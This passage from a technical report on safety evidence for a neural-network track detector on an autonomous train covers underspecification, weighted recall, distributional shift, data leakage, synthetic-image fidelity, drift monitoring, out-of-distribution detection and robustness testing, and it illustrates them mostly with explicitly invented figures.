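where $\mathrm{PI}$ is the performance score, $D_i$ a set of images showing condition $i$, and $v_i$ the threshold for that condition. Schnitzer and colleagues assume for this step that the ODD is properly defined. If it isn't, a condition that someone forgot simply produces no test, and the requirement becomes easier to meet the more conditions the team forgets. They recognise that they can't easily show the list to be complete, and add a separate search for unknown weaknesses (G3.3). A reviewer should therefore treat a pass on VR3.2 as worth little until the team has produced evidence on the ODD itself.

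### Intended, specified and implemented behaviour

The developers could describe the line perfectly and still specify the wrong behaviour. Abrecht and colleagues use a model by Stellet and colleagues that shows a system's intended, specified and implemented behaviour as three overlapping circles. Ideally the circles would coincide, but in practice a behaviour can lie in any combination of them, as in these invented examples for the track detector.

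| Behaviour | Intended | Specified | Implemented | Result of testing against the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking rails in daylight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Marking rails in fog | Yes | Yes | No | Fail |
| Marking rails on concrete slabs | Yes | No | Yes | No test |
| Marking overgrown rails | Yes | No | No | No test |
| Marking only the metal of the rails | No | Yes | Yes | Pass |
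| Marking disused sidings | No | Yes | No | Fail |
| Marking pipes beside the line | No | No | Yes | No test |

A test against the specification can reveal only differences between the specified and the implemented circles. Such a test handles the fog correctly, but it gives no warning about overgrown rails or pipes, and it passes the metal-only masks, which the obstacle software can't use. The concrete slabs are a less obvious problem because the detector copes with them today, but no test will fail if the next version doesn't.

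Much of a neural network's specification is implicit. Developers express what they want through the training images, their labels and the loss function, without writing it down as a list of behaviours. For example, the specification of "track" may be 20,000 masks that mark the track in training images.

The developers can get closer to the intention by testing what the mask is for. They could take scenes in which the position of a person relative to the rails is known from a survey, run the detector and the obstacle software together, and require the software to classify the person correctly as on or off the train's path. A detector trained to mark only metal might score an IoU of 0.95 against its own labels and then fail this test as soon as someone stands between the rails. (The score is invented.)

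This evidence is better than another comparison with the labels, because it doesn't rely on the labelling guidelines. But it covers only the situations the testers thought of. It also doesn't show which part is at fault. The obstacle software might compensate for a poor mask in every test scene and then fail to on a curve.

### Underspecification

Even if the specification and the labels are right and the detector scores well on fresh test images, there may be many different networks that would have achieved the same score. The data and the training method do not determine which of these networks the developers get, because training starts from random parameters and usually presents the images in random order. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification.

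In an invented example, one detector has learned to identify track by two parallel bright lines and another by a strip of brown gravel. Both score 0.91 because all the training and test images show rails on gravel. The second detector fails on a bridge where the rails lie on concrete.

D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, gave the problem its name in machine learning in 2020. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. On ordinary test images, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The copies therefore performed almost the same on the ordinary test but differed noticeably on a task for which nobody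 had selected them. The researchers also found that networks for grading photographs of the retina varied more on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data, which is close to the train's situation.

All 50 copies got much worse on pixelated images, by about 56 points on average, and the differences between them were small by comparison. An engineer would have rejected every one of them for pixelated input.

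The spread can be much larger. A year earlier, McCoy, Min and Linzen had trained 100 copies of the language model BERT, differing only in random seed, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. On pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

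Later studies disagree about how far ordinary test scores can be trusted. In 2021, Miller and colleagues compared many image models and found that those with higher accuracy on ordinary test images usually also did better on images from a different source, and that the relationship was often nearly linear. Teney and colleagues found real data sets where the relationship was reversed, and argued that earlier studies could miss this because of how they selected their models. For the train, it's reasonable to prefer the detector with the higher mIoU when nothing else is known, but not to treat two detectors as interchangeable because their mIoU is equal.

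A requirement can use the variation between seeds. The developers train ten track detectors that differ only in the seed, then test them on images that differ from the training data in ways that matter on the line, such as concrete track, a new camera or wet sleepers. They require the worst of the ten to meet the threshold under each condition. In a hypothetical result, all ten score between 0.90 and 0.91 on the ordinary test images, but between 0.61 and 0.86 on concrete track.

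Installing the detector that scored 0.86 may be acceptable if the team also tests it on fresh images of concrete track, but the evidence applies only to that one set of parameters. If the team retrains it with the same method next year, it may get a detector that scores 0.61. The better remedy is to add concrete track to the training data and repeat the experiment, because the wide spread in scores shows that the present data do not determine this behaviour.

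A narrow spread is weaker evidence because all ten networks share the same training images and architecture, so they may all have learned to look for gravel. The developers can also measure the spread only on differences they know about, which is the same limitation the ODD has.

### Metrics that treat all errors alike

Willers and colleagues give the example of a car with an automated emergency brake that is travelling at 30 km/h and fails to detect a pedestrian 500 m away. The missed detection almost certainly has no effect on safety, but under common metrics, it counts the same as missing a person directly in front of the car. They conclude that such metrics will "inevitably" make the network look less safe than it is.

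That is right for this pedestrian but not in general. If a detector finds everyone in the distance and misses people nearby, the easy successes will raise its average and make it look safer than it is. Which errors matter also depends on the vehicle. With a one-second reaction time and firm braking at 7 m/s², the car stops in about 13 m. A train travelling at 120 km/h and braking at 0.8 m/s² needs about 700 m, so for the train the person at 500 m may already be too close. (The braking figures are assumptions.)

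Recall, counted here in people instead of pixels, can take this into account by giving each person a weight:

$$R_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is 1 if the detector finds person $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ reflects how much a miss would matter. If all weights are equal, this is ordinary recall. If $w_i$ is 1 for people on or near the train's path within its stopping distance and 0 for everyone else, it is recall for the people the train could hit.

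An invented test set contains 200 people, 40 relevant in this sense and 160 not. The last column of the table gives each relevant person a weight of 10 and each of the others a weight of 1.

| Detector | Relevant people found (of 40) | Others found (of 160) | Ordinary recall | Recall for relevant people | Weighted recall (10 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 142 | 90% | 95% | 93.2% |
| B | 24 | 156 | 90% | 60% | 70.7% |
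| C | 36 | 160 | 98% | 90% | 92.9% |

A and B have the same ordinary recall, but B misses 16 people in front of the train and A misses two. Someone choosing by ordinary recall would pick C, which misses four. The weighted score hardly distinguishes A from C, because C finds 18 more people who were in no danger, and this offsets its two extra misses. A safety requirement should therefore set a separate minimum recall for people in front of the train, and developers can keep the weighted score for comparing designs.

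Abrecht and colleagues describe risk as exposure multiplied by severity. If the test images represent normal operation, the data already reflect exposure, so the weights on the images need to add only severity. But developers often add extra images of rare, dangerous situations, which has a similar effect to increasing the weight of those situations. If they also give these images a high weight, they count the same consideration twice.

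The developers also have to decide who was relevant without relying on the system under test. If they use the track detector's own mask to decide who is on the track, a person standing on a stretch that the mask leaves out will count as irrelevant, and the score will not include the failure. Using a map or hand-drawn labels would avoid this.

The track detector's mIoU has the same weakness, and perspective makes it severe. On flat, straight track, the space between the rails appears in the image as a triangle that narrows towards the horizon. If the bottom edge of the image shows the track 10 m ahead, the part more than 100 m away is a triangle with a tenth of the height and width, so it takes up 1% of the area. A detector that marks the first 100 m perfectly and nothing beyond it has an IoU of 0.99. If the track is visible up to 500 m away, the same detector has found 90 of the 490 visible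 metres, or 18%. It would pass any plausible mIoU threshold but be of little use on a train that needs 700 m to stop. Requiring a minimum IoU for each band of distance would reveal the problem.

Sometimes developers don't know in advance which group to examine. In safe.trAIn, Weiß and colleagues used Semantic Performance Discrepancy to search for weak groups automatically. This method cuts each pedestrian out of the image and uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, to describe the person by attributes from the ODD, such as age and clothing. A second program then looks for combinations of up to four attributes on which the detector does much worse than average. The researchers applied the method to a pedestrian detector on RailSem19, a public set of railway scenes, and identified the five weakest groups.

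CLIP's descriptions were good on artificial images but considerably worse on real ones, especially for less obvious features such as posture and accessories, so some of the weak groups may be mistaken. A weak group also isn't necessarily dangerous, since the detector may do badly on people in dark coats who are all standing on platforms. And because the attributes come from the ODD, the search can't find a weakness that depends on something missing from it. If the detector misses people standing in tall grass, and tall grass isn't listed, these failures will be spread across the other groups and may not stand out in any of them.

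## Distributional shift: data coverage, synthetic images and change over time

Distributional shift is the difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in operation. The track detector is developed and tested on past images, but it has to work in future conditions. The shift may exist from the first day, because the train carries a different camera from the one that took those images, or it may grow over the years as the line changes. In both cases, a good test score measures the detector's performance on data that differs from what it receives in operation.

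### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let $x$ be an image and $y$ its correct mask. Let $p$ denote probabilities in the development data and $q$ probabilities in operation, so $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of $y$ given $x$ in the development data. Researchers usually classify shifts by which probability changes between development and operation, as in the overview in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021). The railway examples are invented.

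| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x) \neq q(x)$ | $p(y \mid x) = q(y \mid x)$ | A new camera gives the images different colours |
| Label shift | $p(y) \neq q(y)$ | $p(x \mid y) = q(x \mid y)$ | The train moves to a line with more double track |
| Concept shift | $p(y \mid x) \neq q(y \mid x)$ | $p(x) = q(x)$ | The railway decides that disused sidings no longer count as track |

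The same overview adds sub-population shift, in which only the sizes of the groups within the data change, for example when the train runs in fog more often than before. Definitions of concept shift vary a little. *SHIFT15M* (2021) requires only that $p(y \mid x)$ changes, so the images may change as well.

Label shift can mislead testers even if the model's accuracy on each class stays the same. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. With the proportions found in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester could have got this result by weighting the accuracy for each animal by its share in Germany.

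Weighting cannot make up for a condition that is missing from the test set, as snow might be. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift has a similar problem. It averages the difference between the old and new correct answers over the inputs met in operation. Inputs unlike any in the training data have no old answer, so the measure can take any value.

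Chen and Xia instead pair operational inputs mainly with similar training inputs and compare the answers within each pair. They then derive an upper limit on the error in operation, equal to the error on the development data plus a multiple of each shift. The multiples depend on how sharply the model's output can change when its input changes slightly. For a brittle network, they may be so large that the limit is worthless as safety evidence, so the method looks more useful for comparing shifts.

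Most of the data concerns on the published lists are cases of shift. "Data drift" in the list of 24 is mainly covariate shift that develops over time, and "concept drift" is concept shift. The Bosch entry on distributional shift over time can include either. Domain mismatch and problems with synthetic data are usually covariate shifts that exist before the train first runs. Bias gives some groups the wrong weight, and insufficient coverage is the extreme case in which a group has no weight. A consistent labelling error also fits the definition of concept shift, because the network learns from masks that follow a different rule from the one the railway needs.

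### Covering the combinations of conditions

Suppose the ODD lists 6 kinds of weather, 4 of light, 5 of track and 4 of obstacle (invented numbers). That gives 6 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 480 combinations, and the team may never get to photograph some of them. Combinatorial testing requires only that every pair of values occur together in at least one test. The method comes from software engineering, where interactions between a few components cause nearly all failures.

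This example has 134 pairs. The team needs at least 30 tests to cover them, because weather and track alone form 6 × 5 = 30 pairs and each test can contain only one of those. Thirty well-chosen tests are enough, since each test contains six pairs.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the coverage of a data set $D$ as

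$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

where $U^t$ is the set of all valid combinations of $t$ values and $D^t$ the set of those that occur in $D$. The 30 tests have a coverage of 100% for $t = 2$. For $t = 3$ there are 416 combinations and each test contains four, so the coverage is at most 120/416, or 29%. For $t = 4$ it is 30/480, or 6%. A report of "100% pairwise coverage" is therefore compatible with never having tested the detector in fog, at night, on overgrown track.

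One test per combination is also much weaker evidence for a network than for ordinary software. Ordinary software that handles a combination correctly once will usually do so again, but a network may mark the track in one foggy image and miss it in the next.

Cody and colleagues tested whether coverage is related to errors. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four attributes: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dense the ink is, and its position on a map of the images made by a second network. For digits rotated by 45 degrees, the network classified 49% of images correctly when the training data contained every pair of attribute values in the image, and 18% when at least one pair was missing. They believe this refutes critics who had claimed that coverage and errors are unrelated.

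The result supports them, but it should make a safety engineer cautious. At 90 degrees the network was right on only 21% of images, even among those whose pairs had all appeared in training. At every angle, between 5% and 10% of the pairs in the rotated images were missing from the training data, while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error when they left out the fourth attribute, the map. The attributes in a railway's ODD are like the first three, in that people chose them because they make sense to people. Pairwise coverage can reveal a gap in the data, but it can't show that the detector works in the conditions covered.

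It also takes no account of how often each condition occurs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants data to be complete, spanning the combinations in the ODD, and representative, following the ODD's distribution. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) finds no published process that achieves both. The two aims conflict within a single test set, because a complete set needs a lot of night-time fog, while a representative one consists mostly of ordinary days. Willers and colleagues warn against artificially adding rare scenes to the test set used to estimate general performance. It seems best to keep a separate test set for each aim and report the results separately.

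### The long tail

Both sets will leave out most of the situations that are individually very rare. Suppose the railway network has 1,000 such situations, such as sheep on the line or a tent blown across the rails, and each occurs about once in a million kilometres. If the team records 100,000 km, it will meet about 95 of them. The train will then meet one of the other 905 about every 1,100 km. Recording twice as much would only increase that distance to about 1,200 km. These figures are invented, but the effect is typical of a long tail. The detector will cope with many of the unseen situations, but the team has no direct evidence about which ones.

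Willers and colleagues propose collecting data in two steps. The team first specifies the conditions the data must cover, including tolerances in how the camera is mounted and the ageing of sensors, and checks that the data contain them in the right proportions. It then analyses the raw images, for example with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers. Where the compressed images are sparse, the team looks for more data. This can reveal gaps that the ODD doesn't name. But the autoencoder is trained only on recorded images, so this method is better at finding sparsely covered conditions than ones nobody has recorded.

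### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage is not itself a shift, but it inflates the test score and so can prevent developers from noticing one.

The most common cause is a random split. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), a practitioner describes pooling images from several vehicles and randomly assigning 70% to training and 30% to validation. If the train's developers did this with video at 25 frames per second, 91% of the validation frames would have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. At 120 km/h, the train moves 1.3 m between neighbouring frames.

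Keeping whole journeys together solves that problem, but training and test journeys can still pass the same places. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, measured how much this matters in NAVSIMv1, a benchmark for models that turn sensor data directly into a driving path. They found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. They divided the data by area and trained each model twice, once on the original split and once on the new one. They compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on, although the first version's training data might have included the same places from other drives.

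The three models with cameras or lidar scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower (out of 100) when they had not seen the places before. A fourth model, which receives only the car's own motion and so can't recognise a place, lost 1.5 points. DiffusionDrive lost the most and had evidently memorised the streets. Its loss was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed and 0.7 points elsewhere. On ground that its sensors could not see, the version trained on the original split drew lane centre lines with an IoU of 0.354, compared with 0.097 for the version that had not seen the places.

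Researchers disagree about whether memory explains driving scores. Löwens and colleagues removed the city of Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop for one model, on a benchmark that partly uses artificially re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues repeated this on recorded scenes with two other models and found a drop of about 11 points in Pittsburgh. They leave open whether the effect also occurs in re-rendered scenes. The model without sensors lost 3.3 points there, so memory probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The evidence is stronger for drawing road maps. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), splitting the data by area cut the average precision of mapping models by more than 35 points on one data set and 12 on another.

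*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) repeats the advice to separate data by place, time and features. On a railway, splitting by place means assigning whole sections of line to either training or testing. The team should also leave out a stretch of line between training and test sections that is longer than the camera can see, because the last training image before a boundary would otherwise show the first few hundred metres of the test section.

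Whether to split the training and test images by place depends on what the safety case claims. A train, unlike a car, may only ever run on one line, and in that case it is acceptable for the detector to memorise the line. Memorising it may even help the detector mark rails hidden behind a bush, but the detector may also keep marking the old track after engineers have moved it. Developers could support a claim about that one line by training on last year's images and testing on this year's, with extra images from places where the track has changed. For a claim about regional lines in general, they need to test on lines that the detector has never seen.

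Software can look for leakage after the event by comparing compact fingerprints of images to find near-duplicates. But one practitioner in the 2026 study had found data from the same location recorded in opposite directions. Those images look quite different, so fingerprints would probably miss the leak. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) instead tests a split by leaking more data on purpose and measuring how much the scores rise. On a clean split, leaking 10 to 20% raised the scores sharply. On a split that already leaked, further leakage never raised them by more than 5%. A small rise suggests leakage but doesn't prove it, because a detector that is already close to a perfect score can't improve much either.

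Choosing between versions of a network by repeatedly testing them on the same images is also a form of leakage. Abrecht and colleagues recommend a separate set of images that the developers never receive, but note that repeated evaluations still leak some information about it.

### Synthetic images: similar performance

Developers don't have thousands of photographs of people lying in front of trains, but they can make such images with a simulator, by altering real photographs or with generative AI. The network may respond to these images differently than to real ones. Engineers call this difference the reality gap.

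The gap between synthetic and real images can affect both training and testing. *Data Safety* (2026) used CIFAKE, a collection that includes 60,000 images generated by Stable Diffusion, and found that a model developed on synthetic images may do worse on real ones. It proposes measuring the gap and using it to estimate what proportion of real images developers need to mix in.

Schnitzer and colleagues treat the reality gap as distributional shift and set two goals for it. The first (G2.1) is that the detector performs about equally well on real and synthetic images:

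$$\text{VR2.1:}\quad \left|\,\mathrm{PI}(D_{\mathrm{real}}) - \mathrm{PI}(D_{\mathrm{synth}})\,\right| \le \varepsilon$$

As before, $\mathrm{PI}$ is the mIoU and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. In an invented example, the detector scores 0.88 on real images and 0.91 on synthetic ones, and the tolerance is 0.05. The difference is 0.03, so the requirement is met.

Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the two sets must have the same mix of weather, objects and so on, or the comparison will measure the mix. Even with the same mix, an average can hide the gap. Suppose a quarter of the images in each set show fog:

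| Images | Clear weather | Fog | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Synthetic | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The overall difference is still 0.03, but in fog it is 0.18, so the simulated fog is far too easy. This is a serious problem for the train study, which proposes to test robustness in bad weather on artificially altered images. The team should apply VR2.1 to each condition for which it plans to use synthetic images.

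The requirement also sets no minimum score. A detector that scored 0.40 on both sets would pass it perfectly.

*Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (2024) pairs each real scene with a synthetic copy and checks whether the network finds the same safety-relevant objects in both. In one example, the network detects a nearby car in the real image but misses it in the copy, so engineers would waste time looking for a weakness that doesn't exist. It is worse if the network finds the object only in the copy, because tests on synthetic images would then miss a real weakness. The track detector's developers could use the same method by rebuilding stretches of the actual line in the simulator and comparing the masks metre by metre.

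### Synthetic images: similar activation patterns

The second goal (G2.2) is that the network "perceives" both kinds of image similarly. Schnitzer and colleagues included it because they thought a comparison of scores depends too heavily on the data sets used.

When a network processes an image, each of its neurons outputs a number, its activation. Developers can record the activations at a chosen layer and group images that produce similar ones. Researchers call such a group a neuron activation pattern. The requirement compares how often each pattern occurs:

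$$\text{VR2.2:}\quad \Delta\!\left(P_{\mathrm{real}},\, P_{\mathrm{synth}}\right) \le \varepsilon$$

where $\Delta$ is a measure of the distance between two distributions. A simple one is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose there are three patterns, again with invented figures:

| | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
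| Synthetic images | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Absolute difference | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The distance is (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. If the limit is 0.05, the requirement fails, although the same images passed VR2.1.

The failure shows that the detector responds differently to the two sets at this layer, but not that the difference matters. Pattern C might be a response to the unnaturally smooth gravel in the simulator. If later layers ignore this pattern, the synthetic images may still be good enough. But if the network uses the gravel to find the track, it scored well on the synthetic images because they were too easy. The developers can investigate by looking at the images that produce pattern C, making the simulated gravel rougher and measuring again.

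The result depends heavily on how the developers define the patterns. If they had treated A and C as one pattern, its share would be 0.7 in both sets and the distance would be zero. They should therefore fix the layer and the grouping in advance. With only 100 images in each set, chance alone would produce an average distance of about 0.08 between two sets from the same source, which is over the limit. The developers should also split the real images at random into two halves and measure the distance between them, to see how large a distance can arise by chance.

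Published results seem to conflict on whether networks respond differently to generated images. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) reports that real photographs and images from Stable Diffusion can produce different activations in the hidden layers. Blurring the real photographs also changed the activations, but mild blur or moderate compression did not fully reproduce the difference, so poor image quality explains only part of it. *CoSy* (2024) found that activations for real and synthetic images overlapped strongly and were slightly higher for synthetic images, but it measured only the output neuron for the correct class. A network can apparently produce much the same output from somewhat different internal activations, as the invented detector does when it passes VR2.1 and fails VR2.2.

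Meeting both requirements would still leave out the most important comparison, which is between real and synthetic images of a person lying on the track. The developers can't make this comparison because they have no real images of that scene, which is also why they make synthetic ones. They can show that the simulator is realistic for empty track, platforms and perhaps actors standing at a test site, but they have to assume that it is equally realistic for accidents. The safety case should state this assumption.

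### Drift tests and retraining triggers

Once the train is running, the developers can use a drift test to check whether its images still resemble the development data. The test compares a batch of recent images with a reference set. Abrecht and colleagues mention several things it might detect, including the change from summer to winter, ageing sensors and new technology such as electric scooters, which many detection data sets don't contain.

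Any such test will sometimes raise a false alarm and sometimes miss a real change. Developers can make one kind of error rarer only by making the other more common or by using more data. Suppose the developers of the track detector monitor pattern C, which 20% of the real development images produced. Each week they draw 400 images, far enough apart to count as independent, and raise an alarm if the share producing pattern C is above a threshold. The table gives rough figures for two thresholds if the true share has risen to 25%.

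| Threshold | False alarms when nothing has changed | Chance of missing the change in any one week | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | About one a year | About 1 in 3 | 1.5 weeks |
| 26% | Less than one in ten years | About 2 in 3 | 3 weeks |

A three-week wait may be acceptable for vegetation that grows slowly over the sleepers, but not if a maintenance worker has knocked the camera out of position, so a direct check for this kind of fault is needed before every journey.

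A test for distributional shift that compares January's images with a reference set from the whole of last year will raise an alarm every winter, and staff will learn to ignore it. Using last January's images as the reference set avoids this, provided the detector passed its tests on those images.

A drift test on images alone can't detect pure concept shift. If the railway changes the rule on disused sidings, the images stay the same but the correct masks change. To notice this, somebody has to label a sample of recent images according to the current rules, or the railway has to tell the developers whenever it changes a rule.

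Labelling a sample also helps the developers decide whether to retrain, since a change in the images may be harmless. They could label recent images after each alarm and retrain only if the mIoU has fallen below the requirement. Suppose the drift test gives a false alarm in 2% of weeks and the check on labelled images wrongly finds a drop 5% of the time. If the two errors are independent, the developers will retrain needlessly in 0.1% of weeks, or about once in 20 years. But requiring both checks also means missing more real changes. If the drift test detects a real change in two weeks out of three and the labelled check confirms 90% of these, the procedure detects it in only 60% of weeks. The developers could also label a small sample every month, even without an alarm, which would catch changes that don't affect pattern C as well.

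### Detecting unfamiliar images

Drift tests work on batches, so they can't flag a single unfamiliar image as the train encounters it. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to do this by scoring how unfamiliar each image or pixel is. Many benchmarks report the false-positive rate at 95% detection, where lower is better. Researchers set the threshold so that the method finds 95% of the unfamiliar pixels and misses 5%, then measure the share of normal pixels it also flags.

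*Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) compares methods on RoadAnomaly, a dataset of 60 road images with unusual objects. The table shows some of its results.

| Method | Needs extra training | False-positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| OodDINO | Yes | 2.11% |
| RbA | Yes | 4.92% |
| cDNP | No | 9.80% |
| PEBAL | No | 44.58% |
| InternImage-L | No | 61.55% |

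A high-definition image has about two million pixels, so even the best figure, 2.11%, would fill a square of about 209 by 209 pixels. The 95% also refers to pixels, so a method that reaches it could still miss the edges of every object or miss some small objects completely. Results from 60 images of roads also can't establish an error rate for a railway.

*Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) traces one kind of false alarm to the edges of the road, where the segmentation model draws the road a few pixels too narrow. The paper's method widens the road mask slightly and discards flagged areas that are level with the surface, because real obstacles rise above it or drop below it. This is reasonable for finding obstacles, but a train's track detector also needs warnings about unfamiliar surfaces. Snow between the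 rails is nearly flat, so the filter might discard it.

*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that earlier methods flagged tree trunks in forest scenes as unfamiliar objects. One of these methods was RbA, which ranked second on the RoadAnomaly benchmark. Regional railways run through a lot of forest, so a method that ranks well on a road benchmark still needs to be tested on the railway line.

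Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high if unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose the train checks one image a second for ten hours a day, which makes 36,000 images, and 1 in 10,000 contains something really unfamiliar. A monitor that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other images will give between three and four correct alarms a day and 720 false ones. The train can't brake for all of them. It could require an alarm to persist over several images, or slow down first and brake only if another sensor agrees, but both responses use up part of the stopping distance. (The rates are invented.)

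A monitor can also check the detector's output against a rule. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested such a monitor on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The detector had to detect a pedestrian within 30 m with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 difficult scenarios, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke this rule 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of the violations. The monitor gave no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, and Yang and Wang calculate from this that the true false-alarm rate is probably at most 3.6% per scenario.

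That limit is too high for a railway. If a train went through 100 comparable scenarios a day, the limit would allow three or four false alarms daily. Yang and Wang also measured false alarms only in the easy scenarios, whereas most would presumably come from difficult ones that the detector handles correctly. In the two misses, the detector took a pedestrian for another kind of object, such as a statue, with high confidence, and the rule did not cover this. Yang and Wang see this as a gap in the specification that one more rule would close. It would close this gap, but other rules that nobody has thought of would still be missing.

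### What a monitor adds to a safety case

Monitoring during operation is one of the five pillars of the safe.trAIn project's safety argument, according to *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025). The other four are suitable processes, system redundancy, an understanding of what causes the system's behaviour, and tests with real and simulated data. Thomas and Conrad think single machine-learning components reach only low levels of safety integrity, so the system around them has to compensate for their remaining errors.

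A monitor can do this only if the train responds safely and in time. The project considers a 1% probability of failure on demand an appropriate target. If the perception system misses 5% of the people the train should brake for, and a monitor catches 80% of these failures, the combined failure rate is 0.05 × 0.2 = 1%, which just meets the target.

The monitor's 80% catch rate has to be measured on cases in which the detector fails, not on a general benchmark of unfamiliar images, because the monitor may have trouble with the same scenes as the detector. If fog affects both and the monitor catches only 40% of the detector's failures, the combined rate is 3%. (The rates for the detector and monitor are invented.) The argument should also cover false alarms, because avoiding unjustified emergency braking is one of the safety goals that Thomas and Conrad list.

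Drift tests support a different claim, that the evidence from development still applies. A safety case usually assumes that the train runs in the conditions set out in the ODD, and a drift test lets the team find out when this stops being true. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in the field partly because new risks can arise as the surroundings change. A drift test can't replace evidence from before the first journey, because by the time it raises an alarm, the train has already been running in the new conditions.

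### Why retraining reopens earlier evidence

Retraining a network to correct for drift produces a different network, and every test result in the safety case describes the old one. Because of underspecification, the new network may have different weaknesses even if it scores the same.

Suppose the old track detector failed on 40 of 1,000 test images and the new one fails on 30. This looks like an improvement, but 12 of the 30 might be images that the old network handled correctly. If those 12 show a level crossing where people often walk across the line, the train has become more dangerous there. The developers should therefore compare the two networks image by image and examine every new failure. (These figures are also invented.)

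The labelling guidelines and the annotators' knowledge of them are still valid evidence after the network is retrained, unless the rules have changed. But the developers have to repeat the comparison of real and synthetic images, because the scores and activation patterns are specific to each network. They also have to reset the monitor. If it raises an alarm when pattern C becomes too common, it needs a new reference, because the retrained network may have no pattern that corresponds to C.

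The test data may need replacing as well. Yang and Wang sensibly recommend retraining on the failures the monitor recorded, but the developers can't then use the same recordings to show that the new network has improved. They need other examples of the same problem, from different places and days. After a concept shift, they also have to relabel the old test images, because otherwise a network that correctly ignores the disused sidings will fail the test.

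## Errors of the learned model: robustness, confidence and explanation

A network can learn from accurate labels and representative images and still make dangerous mistakes. It may stop detecting the track because of a few drops of water on the lens, or give a wrong answer with a confidence score near 100%, and its developers may be unable to find out why. The published lists call these concerns lack of robustness, unreliable confidence and lack of explainability. Developers can measure robustness and confidence fairly directly. Explanations are harder to use as evidence because someone first has to show that they are true.

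### Testing each disturbance separately

Schnitzer and colleagues quote an ISO/IEC definition of robustness as maintaining the intended performance "under any circumstances". Nobody can test that, so they set deliberate attacks aside and derive six kinds of natural disturbance from the train's ODD. Real images of these disturbances are scarce, so they propose altering ordinary images, for instance by changing brightness and contrast to imitate different lighting. Requirement VR3.2 sets a minimum score for each disturbance.

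Suppose the limit is an mIoU of 0.80 throughout and the track detector gets these invented scores:

| Disturbance | mIoU | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 0.88 | Pass |
| Low light | 0.85 | Pass |
| Droplets on the lens | 0.71 | Fail |
| Fog | 0.84 | Pass |
| Partly hidden track | 0.82 | Pass |
| Geometric change, such as a tilted image | 0.87 | Pass |

The mean is 0.83, so the detector would meet a requirement on the mean. But a good score on noise doesn't help a train with a wet lens, and rain may keep the lens wet for a whole journey. VR3.2 therefore applies to each condition separately.

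The 0.71 is itself an average. If droplets cover 1%, 3% and 5% of the lens, the scores might be 0.86, 0.79 and 0.48. Testing at several strengths shows the developers where the detector stops being usable. Besides retraining it, they could then fit an air nozzle that keeps the lens nearly dry, or have the train slow down when droplets cover more than 1%.

Each altered image also needs a correct mask. Noise doesn't move the rails, so the old mask remains valid, but if the developers rotate an image they have to rotate its mask as well. The good score for geometric change also leaves out errors in the software that uses the detector's output. If someone knocks the camera so that it points 1 degree to the left, the detector may still mark the right pixels. But if the software that converts pixels into positions still uses the old camera angle, it will place the track about 5 m to the side at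 a distance of 300 m, roughly where a neighbouring track would be. The developers therefore have to test this disturbance on the detector and the obstacle software together.

Single images can't reveal flicker, which Abrecht and colleagues regard as a form of brittleness. Suppose two versions of the detector each lose the distant track in 100 of 1,000 video frames. One loses it in scattered single frames and the other in two unbroken stretches of 50. Their mIoU could be identical, but each stretch lasts two seconds at 25 frames per second, and a train at 120 km/h travels 67 m in that time. Willers and colleagues point out that tracking software can bridge a single missed frame, while several in a row are more serious. A second requirement could limit gaps to, say, 10 frames.

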